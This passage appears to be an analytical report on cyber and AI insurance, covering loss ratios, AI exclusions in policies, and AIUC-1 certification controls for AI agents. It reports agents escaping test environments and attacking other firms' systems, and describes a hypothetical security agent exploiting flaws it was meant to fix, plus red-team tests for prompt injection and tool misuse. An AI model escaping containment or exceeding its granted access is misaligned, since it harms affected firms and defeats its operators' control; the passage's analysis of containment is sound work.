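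Scanning has not replaced questionnaires everywhere. Trout writes that insurers no longer rely on questionnaires alone, while Schwarcz and Wolff write that many still rely mainly on them; both are probably right about different insurers. Outside scans also miss much of what matters. They can find an exposed login page, but not an old account without MFA, an untested backup, or a retailer's removal of its refund agent's $200 cap. Checking these requires inside access, which some insurers now get through partnerships with the cloud companies that host their customers' systems. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further, claiming that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature without ever developing the means to verify policyholders' controls.

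### The soft market returns

By 2022 the loss ratio had fallen back to the mid-40s, and high prices drew in new capital. Cyber prices worldwide began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. They fell 4% in the third quarter of 2026, the 13th straight quarterly decline, according to the Marsh index that Hemenway (2026) describes in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*. US prices were flat that quarter after a run of declines.

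Losses have been rising while prices fell. According to Hinton's account of the NAIC's October 2026 report, the US loss ratio was 53% in 2025, up from 48.7% in 2024 and the highest since the ransomware surge. Claims rose 20%, to 56,323, while total premiums rose only 3.5%, to $9.46 billion. Even that premium growth may not be real. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that the credit rating agency AM Best found premiums basically flat after adjusting for one large insurer, Beazley, moving business from an offshore company to the US.

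AM Best also found that claims involving lawsuits by third parties were up 30%. These take years to settle, so the final cost for 2025 could be higher than the first figures. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes a scenario in which insurers underprice cover for another year or two, then sharply raise premiums and tighten underwriting, as they did in 2021.

It's less clear that the soft market has weakened security requirements again. Hemenway reports that underwriters still look closely at cyber risks linked to ransomware, suppliers and AI. But across commercial insurance, buyers have been getting higher limits and lower deductibles, so they bear less of each loss. The number of firms that insurers cannot afford to examine is also growing. In 2025, 62.8% of US cyber policies were endorsements that add a little cyber cover to another policy, and they brought in 3.9% of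 premiums. That is roughly $80 to $100 per policy per year, too little to pay for an hour of a security specialist's time.

### Whether insurers reduced losses

Insurers' loss ratios are weak evidence of how well they prevent losses. In 2025 the US cyber loss ratio was 88% at Berkshire Hathaway and 74% at QBE, but 16% at Beazley and under 4% at Starr. A loss ratio divides claims by premiums, so an insurer can have a low one because it charges more, accepts safer customers or has a lucky year. Beazley's may also be low partly because of business it had just moved, if the premiums appeared in its US accounts sooner than the claims did. At-Bay, which built its business on monitoring policyholders, had one of the higher ratios, at 73%, but this doesn't show that monitoring fails, since At-Bay may charge less or insure riskier firms.

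Selection makes claims rates misleading too. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, half of which use MFA. The chance of a serious attack each year is 1% for firms with MFA and 3% for those without it, so the insurer expects 20 claims a year. It then requires MFA. If all 500 firms without it leave, the insurer expects five claims a year from the 500 that remain. Its claims rate falls from 2% to 1%, although no firm has become safer. If instead 200 of the 500 install MFA to keep their cover and the other 300 leave, attacks across the original 1,000 firms fall from 20 a year to 16. The insurer's claims rate is 1% in both cases, so it cannot tell from that rate whether its requirement prevented any attacks.

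The same difficulty affects comparisons between insured and uninsured firms. Insured firms tend to be larger, and a firm that buys cyber insurance has already thought about security. It may also have had to install MFA to qualify. If insured firms have better security, some of the difference existed before they were insured.

Recent claims figures are mixed. Among Chubb's policyholders with at least $1 billion in revenue, claims fell from about 15 per 100 policies to about 10, as better controls should achieve. But the average claim doubled to about $4.4 million, so the cost per 100 policies rose from about $33 million to $44 million. Smaller firms' average claim fell by about a third, to $142,000. Security may have got worse beyond the firms that buy insurance. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known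 to exploit, down from 38%.

Insurers can influence only the firms they cover, and only an estimated 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized businesses buy cyber insurance. The moral hazard a policy creates depends on how much of a loss it leaves with the firm, and estimates of that share vary widely. Trout and colleagues cite a finding that insurance covers only 28% of the losses in the average breach at an insured firm. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports that the broker Willis studied 5,500 claims and concluded that insurance adequately covered more than 95% of average data breach losses. Brokers have an interest in showing that policies pay, and a study of claims probably leaves out costs that nobody claimed for, such as lost customers. But if Willis is even roughly right, insured firms have less reason to be careful than the 28% figure implies.

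The evidence suggests that insurers raised basic security among the firms they covered, mostly after 2020 and mostly by refusing applicants. No good study shows how large the effect was, or that it outweighed moral hazard.

### Ransom payments and third-party moral hazard

Insurance can also change the behaviour of people outside the contract, which is called third-party moral hazard. With ransomware, the worry is that attackers will attack more often, or demand more, because insurers pay.

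Paying a single ransom can make sense for an insurer. If restoring a firm's files would cost $3 million and the criminals want $1 million, the insurer saves $2 million by paying. But the ransom also funds the next attack, probably on another insurer's customer, so each insurer keeps the whole saving and bears only a small part of the harm. An insurer that covered every possible victim would be more reluctant to pay.

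Some attackers look for insured victims. A member of REvil, a ransomware gang, said in a 2021 interview that the gang liked to hack insurers first and then attack their customers. In a 2023 study of several hundred Dutch cases, Tom Meurs and colleagues found that insured victims were no more likely to pay a ransom, but when they did, they paid nearly three times as much as uninsured victims. This may be partly because insured firms are richer or depend more on their computers, which is hard to rule out with police data.

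Other evidence suggests that insurers are not the main reason ransomware pays. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay. By Coveware's count, the share of its clients who paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 25% at the end of 2024, while far more firms bought cyber insurance. Meurs and colleagues found that having restorable backups had the biggest influence on whether a victim paid, and insurers had been demanding backups.

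Insurers have dealt with a similar problem in kidnapping. Anja Shortland's 2019 book *Kidnap* describes how a small group of insurers at Lloyd's keeps ransoms down by using experienced negotiators and refusing to pay quickly. Those insurers are few enough to enforce these practices on each other, whereas cyber insurers are far more numerous. In 2021, however, AXA's French business stopped offering new policies that reimburse ransoms.

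Fraudsters who target AI agents could create the same problem on a smaller scale. A retailer whose insurer pays for false refunds has less reason to challenge doubtful claims, and professional fraudsters would soon learn which retailers rarely do.

### Is cyber insurance a warning for AI?

Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurance will fail to improve safety for the same reasons. Few firms have to report AI failures, so insurers will see only a small, unrepresentative share of them. Insurers will find AI systems even harder to assess than computer networks, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. Accumulation risk will also make insurers cautious about how much cover they sell. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to set premiums by size and industry again, and to spend more effort on protecting policyholders from lawsuits than on preventing harm.

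They allow exceptions for self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and visible enough for insurers to learn from, and for some narrow uses of AI, where a few insurers have long guaranteed the performance of systems. They also accept that AI failures are often accidents, whereas cyberattacks are almost always deliberate. Accidents should be easier to predict, but they think AI is changing too fast for insurers to benefit. They conclude that governments should not wait for insurers before requiring companies to report failures and to test and audit their systems. The US did not pass a law requiring reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, twenty years after California's law.

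Trout answers that cyber insurers have started to solve these problems, and that AI insurers can start with their solutions. An insurer that can't price a precaution can still require it, as cyber insurers did with MFA. Trout also thinks the shortage of past claims matters less than it seems, because anyone can test an AI system cheaply by attacking it (red-teaming), and insurers already know what a copyright suit costs. Finally, Trout argues that even a crude premium based on size and industry rises as a company does more business, which discourages the company from doing too much.

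That last argument works better for companies that develop AI than for companies that use it. A developer's revenue comes from its AI, so a premium based on revenue rises with the amount of AI it sells. But if a retailer's refund agent goes from deciding 10,000 refunds a year to 30,000, the retailer's revenue and premium would hardly change. Pricing copied from cyber insurance would therefore barely discourage firms like this from giving their agents more autonomy.

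MFA is also an imperfect precedent for limits on agents. It takes an employee a few seconds at each login and doesn't restrict what the firm can do. Some limits on agents, such as logging every action, are similar. But a refund cap or an approval step reduces the savings for which the retailer bought the agent. Retailers will resist these limits harder than they resisted MFA, and in a soft market some insurer will probably offer to cover them without the limits. For this reason, Trout and colleagues want reinsurers and regulators to press for minimum requirements.

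The two sides disagree less about policy than about insurers. Trout also wants laws requiring companies to disclose failures, because insurers and policyholders have less reason to focus on hiding evidence that they have to publish. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are optimistic about the market's growth. They predict that AI cover will start small and become a thriving business, as cyber cover did. Schwarcz and Wolff could agree with that, since their complaint is that cyber insurance thrived without making firms much safer.

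### The end of silent cyber cover

Insurers also changed their policies to say which cyber losses they covered, after discovering they had been covering some by accident. In June 2017 attackers hid malicious software, later known as NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to companies around the world and wiped their computers. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. Trout puts the total cost at roughly $10 billion, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the insured part at about $3 billion.

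Two of the largest victims claimed on their property insurance. The drug company Merck, which lost tens of thousands of computers, claimed $1.4 billion under policies that covered any risk to its property they didn't exclude. The food company Mondelez claimed more than $100 million from Zurich. Neither company's policies clearly excluded cyberattacks, so the insurers relied on an old exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

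A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. He reasoned that courts had only applied such wording to traditional warfare, and that insurers had not changed the wording despite knowing about cyberattacks by governments for years. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. Mondelez and Zurich had settled in 2022, during their trial, so their case produced no ruling.

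Cyber insurers' loss ratio stayed low in 2017, the year of NotPetya, but this reflects which insurers the claims fell on more than how well anyone had judged the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes from the low ratio that cyber insurers had priced such attacks successfully. However, Merck's claim alone was nearly half of the insured loss from NotPetya, and it fell on property insurers, who had not priced such attacks at all.

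British regulators had begun to worry about silent cover before the attack. In July 2017 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers in the UK, told them to identify and manage it, and in January 2019 it asked for plans to reduce it. Lloyd's then required its insurers to state whether their policies covered cyber losses, starting in January 2020 with policies for damage to a customer's own property and extending to other types in stages until 2021. Many property insurers chose to exclude cyber losses. The exclusions made cover clearer, but they also removed those insurers' reason to ask about a customer's computer security.

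Cyber insurers, who now carried more of the risk, wanted a war exclusion that would work. Lloyd's required one in its standalone cyber policies from March 2023. These policies must exclude war, as well as state-backed attacks that seriously damage another state's ability to function or defend itself. They must also set out how the insurer and the customer will decide whether a state was responsible. That decision can be slow. Governments took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, and a firm whose computers have stopped working needs the insurance money sooner.

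Silent cover has not disappeared. Insurance Portal's *Non-affirmative coverage a growing regulatory concern* reports that insurance supervisors still regard it as a critical issue in 2026. The credit rating agency Moody's sees it creeping back into property and liability policies, according to Recamara (2026) in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*. Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a date for ending silent AI cover, as regulators did for cyber. Without a deadline, they expect insurers to face disputes like those over NotPetya, about whether policies written before AI agents existed cover what the agents do.

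## How insurers are removing AI losses from standard policies

Most firms that run AI agents already have some cover for AI losses because their policies don't mention AI. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risk. A retailer that installed a refund agent last year may well have paid the same premium as a rival that didn't.

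Insurers want to end this silent cover because the losses could be large and they have little idea how large. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which can pass a whole run of faulty goods before anyone notices, so that one error produces thousands of identical claims. The size of a single claim is also hard to predict. CSIS notes that the amounts paid or claimed over false statements by AI systems have ranged from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada paid to the $110 million claimed from Google for defamation. Testudo, which sells AI insurance, counted nearly eleven times as many US lawsuits over generative AI by 2025 as by 2021, though few existed in 2021.

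Insurers also know little about what their customers do with AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in 2025 and warned that most of the answers reflected opinion, because underwriters collect little data on AI use. An insurer can respond by asking customers more questions or by excluding AI from its policies.

### The Insurance Services Office forms

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for US insurers. A law firm estimates that about 82% of US property and liability policies are based on ISO forms, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers asked for a way to exclude generative AI, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big "I", a trade association of independent insurance agents.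 Three endorsements that let them do so took effect in January 2026, and they change a policy only if the insurer attaches them.

A general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B is for personal and advertising injury, such as libel. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the wording of all three forms:

| Form | What it removes when the loss arises out of generative AI |
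|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products already sold and work already finished |

If a builder's AI tool writes an advertisement that libels a competitor, CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 both remove the builder's cover. If the tool miscalculates a load and a balcony falls on someone, CG 40 47 removes the cover but CG 40 48 does not.

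The forms share one definition, which covers any machine-learning system that learns from data and has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, pictures or software. An agent that runs on a language model clearly fits. It is less clear whether a fraud checker that only outputs a score creates a "response". The definition depends on what a system can produce, not what it is allowed to do, so a program that suggests email subject lines meets it as fully as an agent that controls a warehouse.

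The exclusions are broad because US courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only some causal link, so AI need not be the main cause of the loss. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes describes a contractor who uses AI only for one estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could apply to the claim. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the exclusion may also apply when the AI belongs to a supplier or consultant. The wording makes no exception for AI work that an employee has checked.

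These forms matter more to a builder than to the retailer, because general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses such as bad refunds. The forms would still affect the retailer if its agent libelled a customer.

### Berkley's wider exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers' liability, professional liability and fiduciary liability insurance (which covers people who manage employee benefit plans). National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* gives the full text.

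Berkley excludes claims that arise from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, no matter who used or built it. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers how to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, not only generative systems, so it probably includes the credit scores and stock forecasts that firms have used for years. Because an alleged use is enough, a firm could lose its cover when a claimant wrongly blames AI. The exclusion also expressly includes promises made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent. If Air Canada had held a professional liability policy with this wording, the exclusion would clearly have applied to Moffatt's claim.

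Berkley's excluded claims include those over inadequate AI policies or training, and over breach of any duty concerning the "containment" of AI. A firm sued over how it contained its agent therefore has no cover, even if it contained the agent carefully.

Other insurers have chosen something in between. Hamilton excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI, which it defines by examples such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, according to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a similar exclusion, taken from an actual policy, that applies only to the insured firm's own use of AI. Haynes Boone also reminds buyers that they can negotiate such wording.

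Courts may not apply these exclusions as broadly as insurers wrote them. Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers who represent policyholders, points out that judges read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. If shareholders sue directors over both an AI agent and a botched acquisition, the insurer may still have to defend the whole suit. And once a firm uses AI in nearly everything it does, an exclusion for any loss involving AI could leave it with almost no cover, a result courts have often refused to allow.

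The new wording may help firms claim under their old policies. Many general liability policies cover injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues later. A firm can argue that an insurer would not have needed an AI exclusion in 2026 if its 2023 policy had already excluded AI. Verisk responds that insurers never wrote general liability policies with generative AI in mind, so the forms only clarify what they intended. PropertyCasualty360 reports Verisk's position but concludes that attaching a form will generally reduce cover.

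Merck overcame an exclusion that did not mention cyberattacks in its NotPetya case, but firms will find it harder to overcome one that names AI. A lawyer told Carrier Management that, as of July 2026, no leading case had settled how courts will read the new wording.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

In most US states, state-licensed insurers have to file new policy wording with the regulator. These filings show that insurers want the option to exclude AI losses, but not how many customers have lost cover.

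Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, found no generative AI exclusions in mid-2025 but 4,078 filing records by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. Insurance Business' *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) lists Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the insurers that had filed by April. That title overstates the evidence, because Trades Coverage counted filings, and an insurer may attach a filed form to every policy it sells or to none.

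Estimates of how often regulators approve the exclusions differ. The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. Insuraviews, which analyses filings, put the rate at just over 41% for filings between January and late April. Regulators had rejected fewer than 1% of those filings, so most of the rest were presumably still awaiting a decision. The Insuraviews figures imply that regulators approved about 98% of the filings they decided.

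Regulators who refused usually objected to overly broad wording or poor definitions, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, which summarises the Insuraviews data. Others objected to wording that freed the insurer from defending its customer in court, or saw a conflict with new state AI laws.

Much less is known about how widely insurers use the exclusions. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice-president who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG got approval for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. The trade association calls such filings a "back-pocket tool", which underwriters may apply only to customers they consider risky. In 2025 a co-founder of Testudo, who was about to launch a product for firms that lost cover, predicted that 95% of insurers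 would use the ISO exclusions immediately. Nothing published since supports a figure that high. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

Trades Coverage mostly looked at licensed insurers, so the filing counts also miss many exclusions in the specialist market, where insurers generally don't have to file their wording. Some of those insurers were using AI exclusions before the ISO forms existed.

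Competition may slow the adoption of AI exclusions. Commercial insurance prices are falling, and a retailer that finds an exclusion in its renewal offer can ask its broker for a policy without one. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lam argues that exclusions help buyers too, because an underwriter who can't exclude a risk might refuse to insure the customer at all.

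Where insurers use the exclusions, firms may lose cover for large losses first. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a firm's main policy has reached its limit. Suppose a retailer has $1 million of general liability cover and a $10 million umbrella policy, and only the umbrella insurer excludes AI. The retailer would still be covered for a $300,000 claim over its AI agent, but would have to pay $4 million of a $5 million claim itself.

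### Cyber insurers and the authorised agent

Cyber insurers have mostly kept covering AI losses. Claims Journal interviewed eight executives in August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems. It found that insurers were mostly explaining how their existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions. QBE treats AI as a "risk amplifier", so if AI leads to an ordinary cyber incident, the policy still pays. Beazley is developing new cover because its customers want AI risks included in broad cyber policies. MSIG expects to keep revising its wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks alone. In *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, the law firm Fenwick describes cyber policies as the most stable source of AI cover for now.

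Cyber insurers have less reason than directors' liability insurers to exclude AI losses. A cyber insurer already prices data theft and network failures, so it takes on little extra risk by confirming that it covers them when AI is involved. A directors' liability insurer that covered every claim involving AI would take on risks it has never examined.

Some insurers cap AI losses under cyber policies at a small part of the policy's limit. Others are discussing exclusions for a failure in one model that harms many customers at once, or for an agent that works as designed and makes an expensive decision.

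That last exclusion concerns a problem that already exists in cyber policies, most of which pay only after a security event such as unauthorised access. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its network to find and fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one of them, moves through other systems and exposes customers' data. The company bought cyber insurance for this kind of loss, but the insurer could argue that nothing unauthorised happened, because no hacker broke in and the company gave the agent its access on purpose. The company could answer that it authorised the agent to repair flaws, not to exploit them, much as an employee who steals data with a valid password exceeds what the employer allowed.

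Standard cyber precautions don't help much with AI losses. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally studied 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that no standard cyber control would have reduced the harm in 329 of them (92%). Multi-factor authentication, for example, doesn't check whether an agent's decision was within its authority. Kenneally classified the incidents herself, and her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

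If courts accept the company's argument, containment would improve its insurance cover. A company with written limits on what its agent may access could show that the agent exceeded them, which would be much harder for a company that gave its agent full access and a vague instruction.

### One refund agent at three levels of autonomy

The AI exclusions depend little on autonomy, as the example of the retailer's agent shows. At the first level of autonomy, an employee approves every refund the agent proposes. At the second, the agent decides refunds of up to $200 on its own, and at the third it decides all refunds. The table assumes the retailer has general liability cover with CG 40 47, directors' liability cover with Berkley's exclusion, and cyber cover without an AI exclusion. No court has ruled on such facts, so the table gives likely readings of the policy wording.

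| Loss | Policy | Employee approves every refund | Agent decides up to $200 | Agent decides every refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's message falsely calls a customer a fraudster, and the customer sues | General liability | Probably excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Shareholders sue over how managers supervised the agent | Directors' and officers' liability | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
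| The agent sends one customer's card details to another | Cyber | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| The agent pays $900 on a false claim | Cyber | Probably not covered, because an employee approved it | Arguable, because the agent exceeded its cap | Probably not covered, because the agent acted within its authority |

Each of the first three losses has the same result, or nearly the same, at every level. A limit on the agent changes the result only in the last row, and only because cyber policies depend on authorisation. Even then, the retailer would struggle to win its claim. CSIS notes that firms usually need a separate crime policy to cover losses of their own money, and that most don't have one.

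To regain its liability cover, the retailer would have to stop using generative AI for that work or persuade the insurer to remove the exclusion. Restoring the cap, keeping better logs or having staff check the agent's messages would not be enough. If losing cover costs a firm $5,000 a year whatever its agent may do, the firm would lose money on an agent that only drafts replies and saves $4,000 of staff time, but would still gain from one that answers customers alone and saves $100,000. In practice, losing cover would cost more as autonomy increased, because a freer agent can do more damage, but a flat exclusion still most discourages cautious uses that save little.

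Exclusions usefully remove a source of moral hazard. When an insurer stops covering false claims, the retailer no longer has the reason to drop its cap that the insurance gave it. This works only if the retailer knows that it is no longer covered and has enough money to pay for the harm itself.

### Whether insurers regulate AI by withdrawing

CSIS argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of AI deployment in the United States, and that insurers are currently "regulating by withdrawal". It says many businesses are in effect prohibited from doing what they cannot insure. Its main example is from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require proof of insurance, so most shipowners refused the cargo and Iran's exports collapsed.

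Firms don't have to prove that an AI agent is insured before they deploy it. Business customers often require suppliers to carry liability insurance, according to CSIS, but the certificate a supplier sends usually lists the type of policy and its limit, and rarely mentions an AI exclusion. A supplier could therefore lose its AI cover and still meet its customers' requests for proof of insurance.

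CSIS's evidence that cover is disappearing is also weaker than it looks. More than 60 insurers filed exclusions in 2026, but many may not be using them. To show insurers withdrawing cover, CSIS also reproduces a chart based on work by the broker Aon. The chart compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but insurers never covered many of those 90. For example, cyber policies did not cover patent disputes before AI, and firms have long needed other policies for them.

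Firms can adjust to an exclusion only if they notice it. Kenneally says that companies have lost AI cover "unbeknownst to them", often without notice. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, tells brokers that most of their clients haven't checked their cover. Fenwick says insurers sometimes narrow cover through definitions and revised forms, without an obvious AI exclusion, so a firm may discover the change only when it makes a claim. Rosanes writes that large construction companies employ risk managers who watch for new wording, while small contractors depend on their brokers. None of these sources surveyed policyholders, and several of the people giving these warnings sell a remedy, but the warnings fit the way most small firms buy insurance.

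Firms also seem to be using more AI while the exclusions spread. In a survey by the software company ServiceTitan, 38% of contractors said AI had measurably affected their business in 2026, up from 17% in 2025. Contractors are a good test because nearly all the exclusions that Trades Coverage found were for policies that they and other small businesses commonly buy. The exclusions might have slowed the growth in contractors' AI use, but they haven't stopped it.

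CSIS has stronger evidence on who pays for AI losses. Its review of suppliers' contracts found that OpenAI limits its total liability to a business customer to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that other providers offer similar terms. A retailer that pays $20,000 a year for a model could recover at most $20,000 from the provider if a faulty update caused $500,000 of losses. Providers promise more for copyright claims, but not for defamation or an agent's unauthorised actions. If the retailer's insurer has also excluded AI losses, the retailer bears almost the whole loss.

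So far, insurers have mainly gained the right to exclude AI losses. Where they use it, the losses fall on deployers, many of whom don't know they are exposed, so the exclusions are a weak way to regulate AI use. Conditional exclusions could be more useful. Insuraviews expects exclusions to split into two kinds, blanket ones and ones that restore cover for AI use that a firm has disclosed and an auditor can check. A retailer, for example, would then have a reason to keep logs and to tell its insurer when it removes a limit on its AI agent.

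## What controls insurers require before they cover an AI agent

A retailer whose insurer has excluded AI losses can try to buy the cover back. Trout and colleagues report that the head of AI insurance at Munich Re, the German reinsurer, expects many firms to do so. A few insurers and start-ups already sell policies that explicitly cover AI losses. Some examine the AI system before insuring it, which gives them a chance to influence how much it may do on its own.

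Trout and colleagues describe two forms of cover for AI losses. An insurer can add these losses to an existing policy, often with a sub-limit that caps what it pays for them, or sell a separate AI policy, with limits that currently reach $50 million. The largest companies would need ten to a hundred times as much, and Trout and colleagues call the products expensive, scarce and often narrow.

### Performance guarantees and liability cover

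Some AI policies pay when a system performs worse than its developer promised, and others pay when a system harms someone who then sues. Suppose a developer guarantees that its refund agent will decide 97% of refunds correctly and promises to compensate the retailer for any shortfall. Over a year the agent handles 10,000 refunds averaging $50 and gets only 94% right. The developer owes the retailer $15,000 for the 300 extra mistakes, and a performance policy would reimburse the developer. If the agent instead calls one honest customer a fraudster and the customer sues, the retailer needs liability cover, because a single mistake would barely change the accuracy rate on which the performance policy pays.

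Munich Re has sold performance cover since 2018 under the name aiSure. It first studies how the customer built its model and what could make it fail, such as training data that does not represent real cases. It then estimates from past results how often the model will underperform. The company considers this cover suited to frequent, small losses, though aiSure can also pay for some legal liabilities. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes a version, aiSelf, for firms that use AI in their own operations.

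In February 2026 the specialist insurer Mosaic began selling cover based on aiSure to AI developers and vendors, with a limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic underwrites and markets the policy (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*), which pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the insurer sets each target individually, based on the model and on what the developer has guaranteed to its customer.

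These guarantees restrict autonomy because Munich Re, as its Michael Berger told Emerj, cannot guarantee a model's performance outside the uses agreed with the client. If the agreement covers refunds of up to $200, a retailer that lets the agent decide $2,000 refunds could lose the guarantee. But the accuracy target does not depend on the stakes, so an agent that gets 97% of refunds right meets it whether the average refund is $50 or $150.

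Armilla, a Canadian start-up, combines the two kinds of cover. In 2025 it began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, that pay legal costs and damages when someone sues over an AI tool that has underperformed. Armilla first tests the tool to establish how well it works. As an example of underperformance, the Financial Times described a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Under such a policy, Air Canada could have claimed for Moffatt's damages only if its chatbot had performed worse than expected overall, not just because it was wrong about one fare.

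In 2024, AXA XL added an endorsement to its cyber policies for companies that build their own generative AI. It covers data poisoning (someone corrupting the training data), infringement of rights to use data, and breaches of the EU's AI Act. The endorsement therefore applies more to how a firm builds a model than to what an agent does with it. Testudo, which works with insurers at Lloyd's, covers lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI.

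### How a company gets an AI agent certified

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its insurance to a published list of controls. It launched publicly in July 2025 with a plan to offer a standard, audits and liability cover together (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Its standard, AIUC-1, addresses privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, 65 of which are mandatory.

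ElevenLabs, which employs Limebear, was the first company to get insurance this way. It makes voice software that other businesses use to build agents for customer support, sales and scheduling, so in most cases ElevenLabs is the developer and its customers are the deployers.

An applicant for AIUC-1 certification first chooses which agents to certify. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, advises starting with those that make the most decisions alone, see the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. (Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard.) The requirements depend on what the agent can do. An agent that only writes text has fewer requirements to meet than one that runs code, and a voice agent undergoes tests specific to speech.

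Next, the applicant gives AIUC its policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures. AIUC identifies what is missing and helps the applicant fix it. AIUC then attacks the agent with tests based on real AI failures, trying to make it invent facts, leak data, follow instructions hidden in a message, or misuse its tools. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk.

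After the tests, an accredited auditor such as Schellman, BSI or Sensiba checks the remaining evidence. Sensiba says this includes the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The auditor writes a report and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

An AIUC-1 certificate makes a company eligible for insurance. ElevenLabs quotes AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, as saying that unnamed "leading insurers" offer AI cover to certified companies. A podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, *AIUC-1*, describes the insurance as coming through Lloyd's. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the ElevenLabs policy covers the actions of agents that its customers deploy. This could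 include losses from an agent giving a customer wrong information, as Air Canada's chatbot did.

ElevenLabs' customers can also certify their own agents. Limebear says up to 75% of the requirements are already met for agents built on its platform. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, took four weeks to certify an agent that answers questions about homes, and its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests.

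A developer's certificate shows less about an agent once a customer has connected it to their own systems. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warns that a provider's certificates do not show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

### Which controls limit autonomy

The full text of the standard, which AIUC attached to that response, divides controls into "shoulds" and "mays". The shoulds are presumably mandatory, because AIUC describes one of the mays, human approval of sensitive actions, as a supplemental control that a company can select. The standard also makes a few whole requirements optional. The table lists the controls that most directly affect what an agent can do alone.

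| Control | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can use only approved tools, and software checks each request before it runs | D003 | Should |
| The agent's unsupervised actions have rate limits and transaction caps | D003 | Should |
| The company monitors and logs every use of a tool | D003 | Should |
| The agent can reach only approved systems | B006 | Should |
| The agent sees only the data its task needs | A003 | Should |
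| A person approves sensitive actions | D003 | May |
| Code that the agent writes runs in a sandbox | B006 | May |
| The agent gets permissions only for the subtask at hand | A003 | May |
| The company flags high-risk outputs for human review | C007 | Optional requirement |
| Users can pause, stop or redirect the agent | C009 | Optional requirement |

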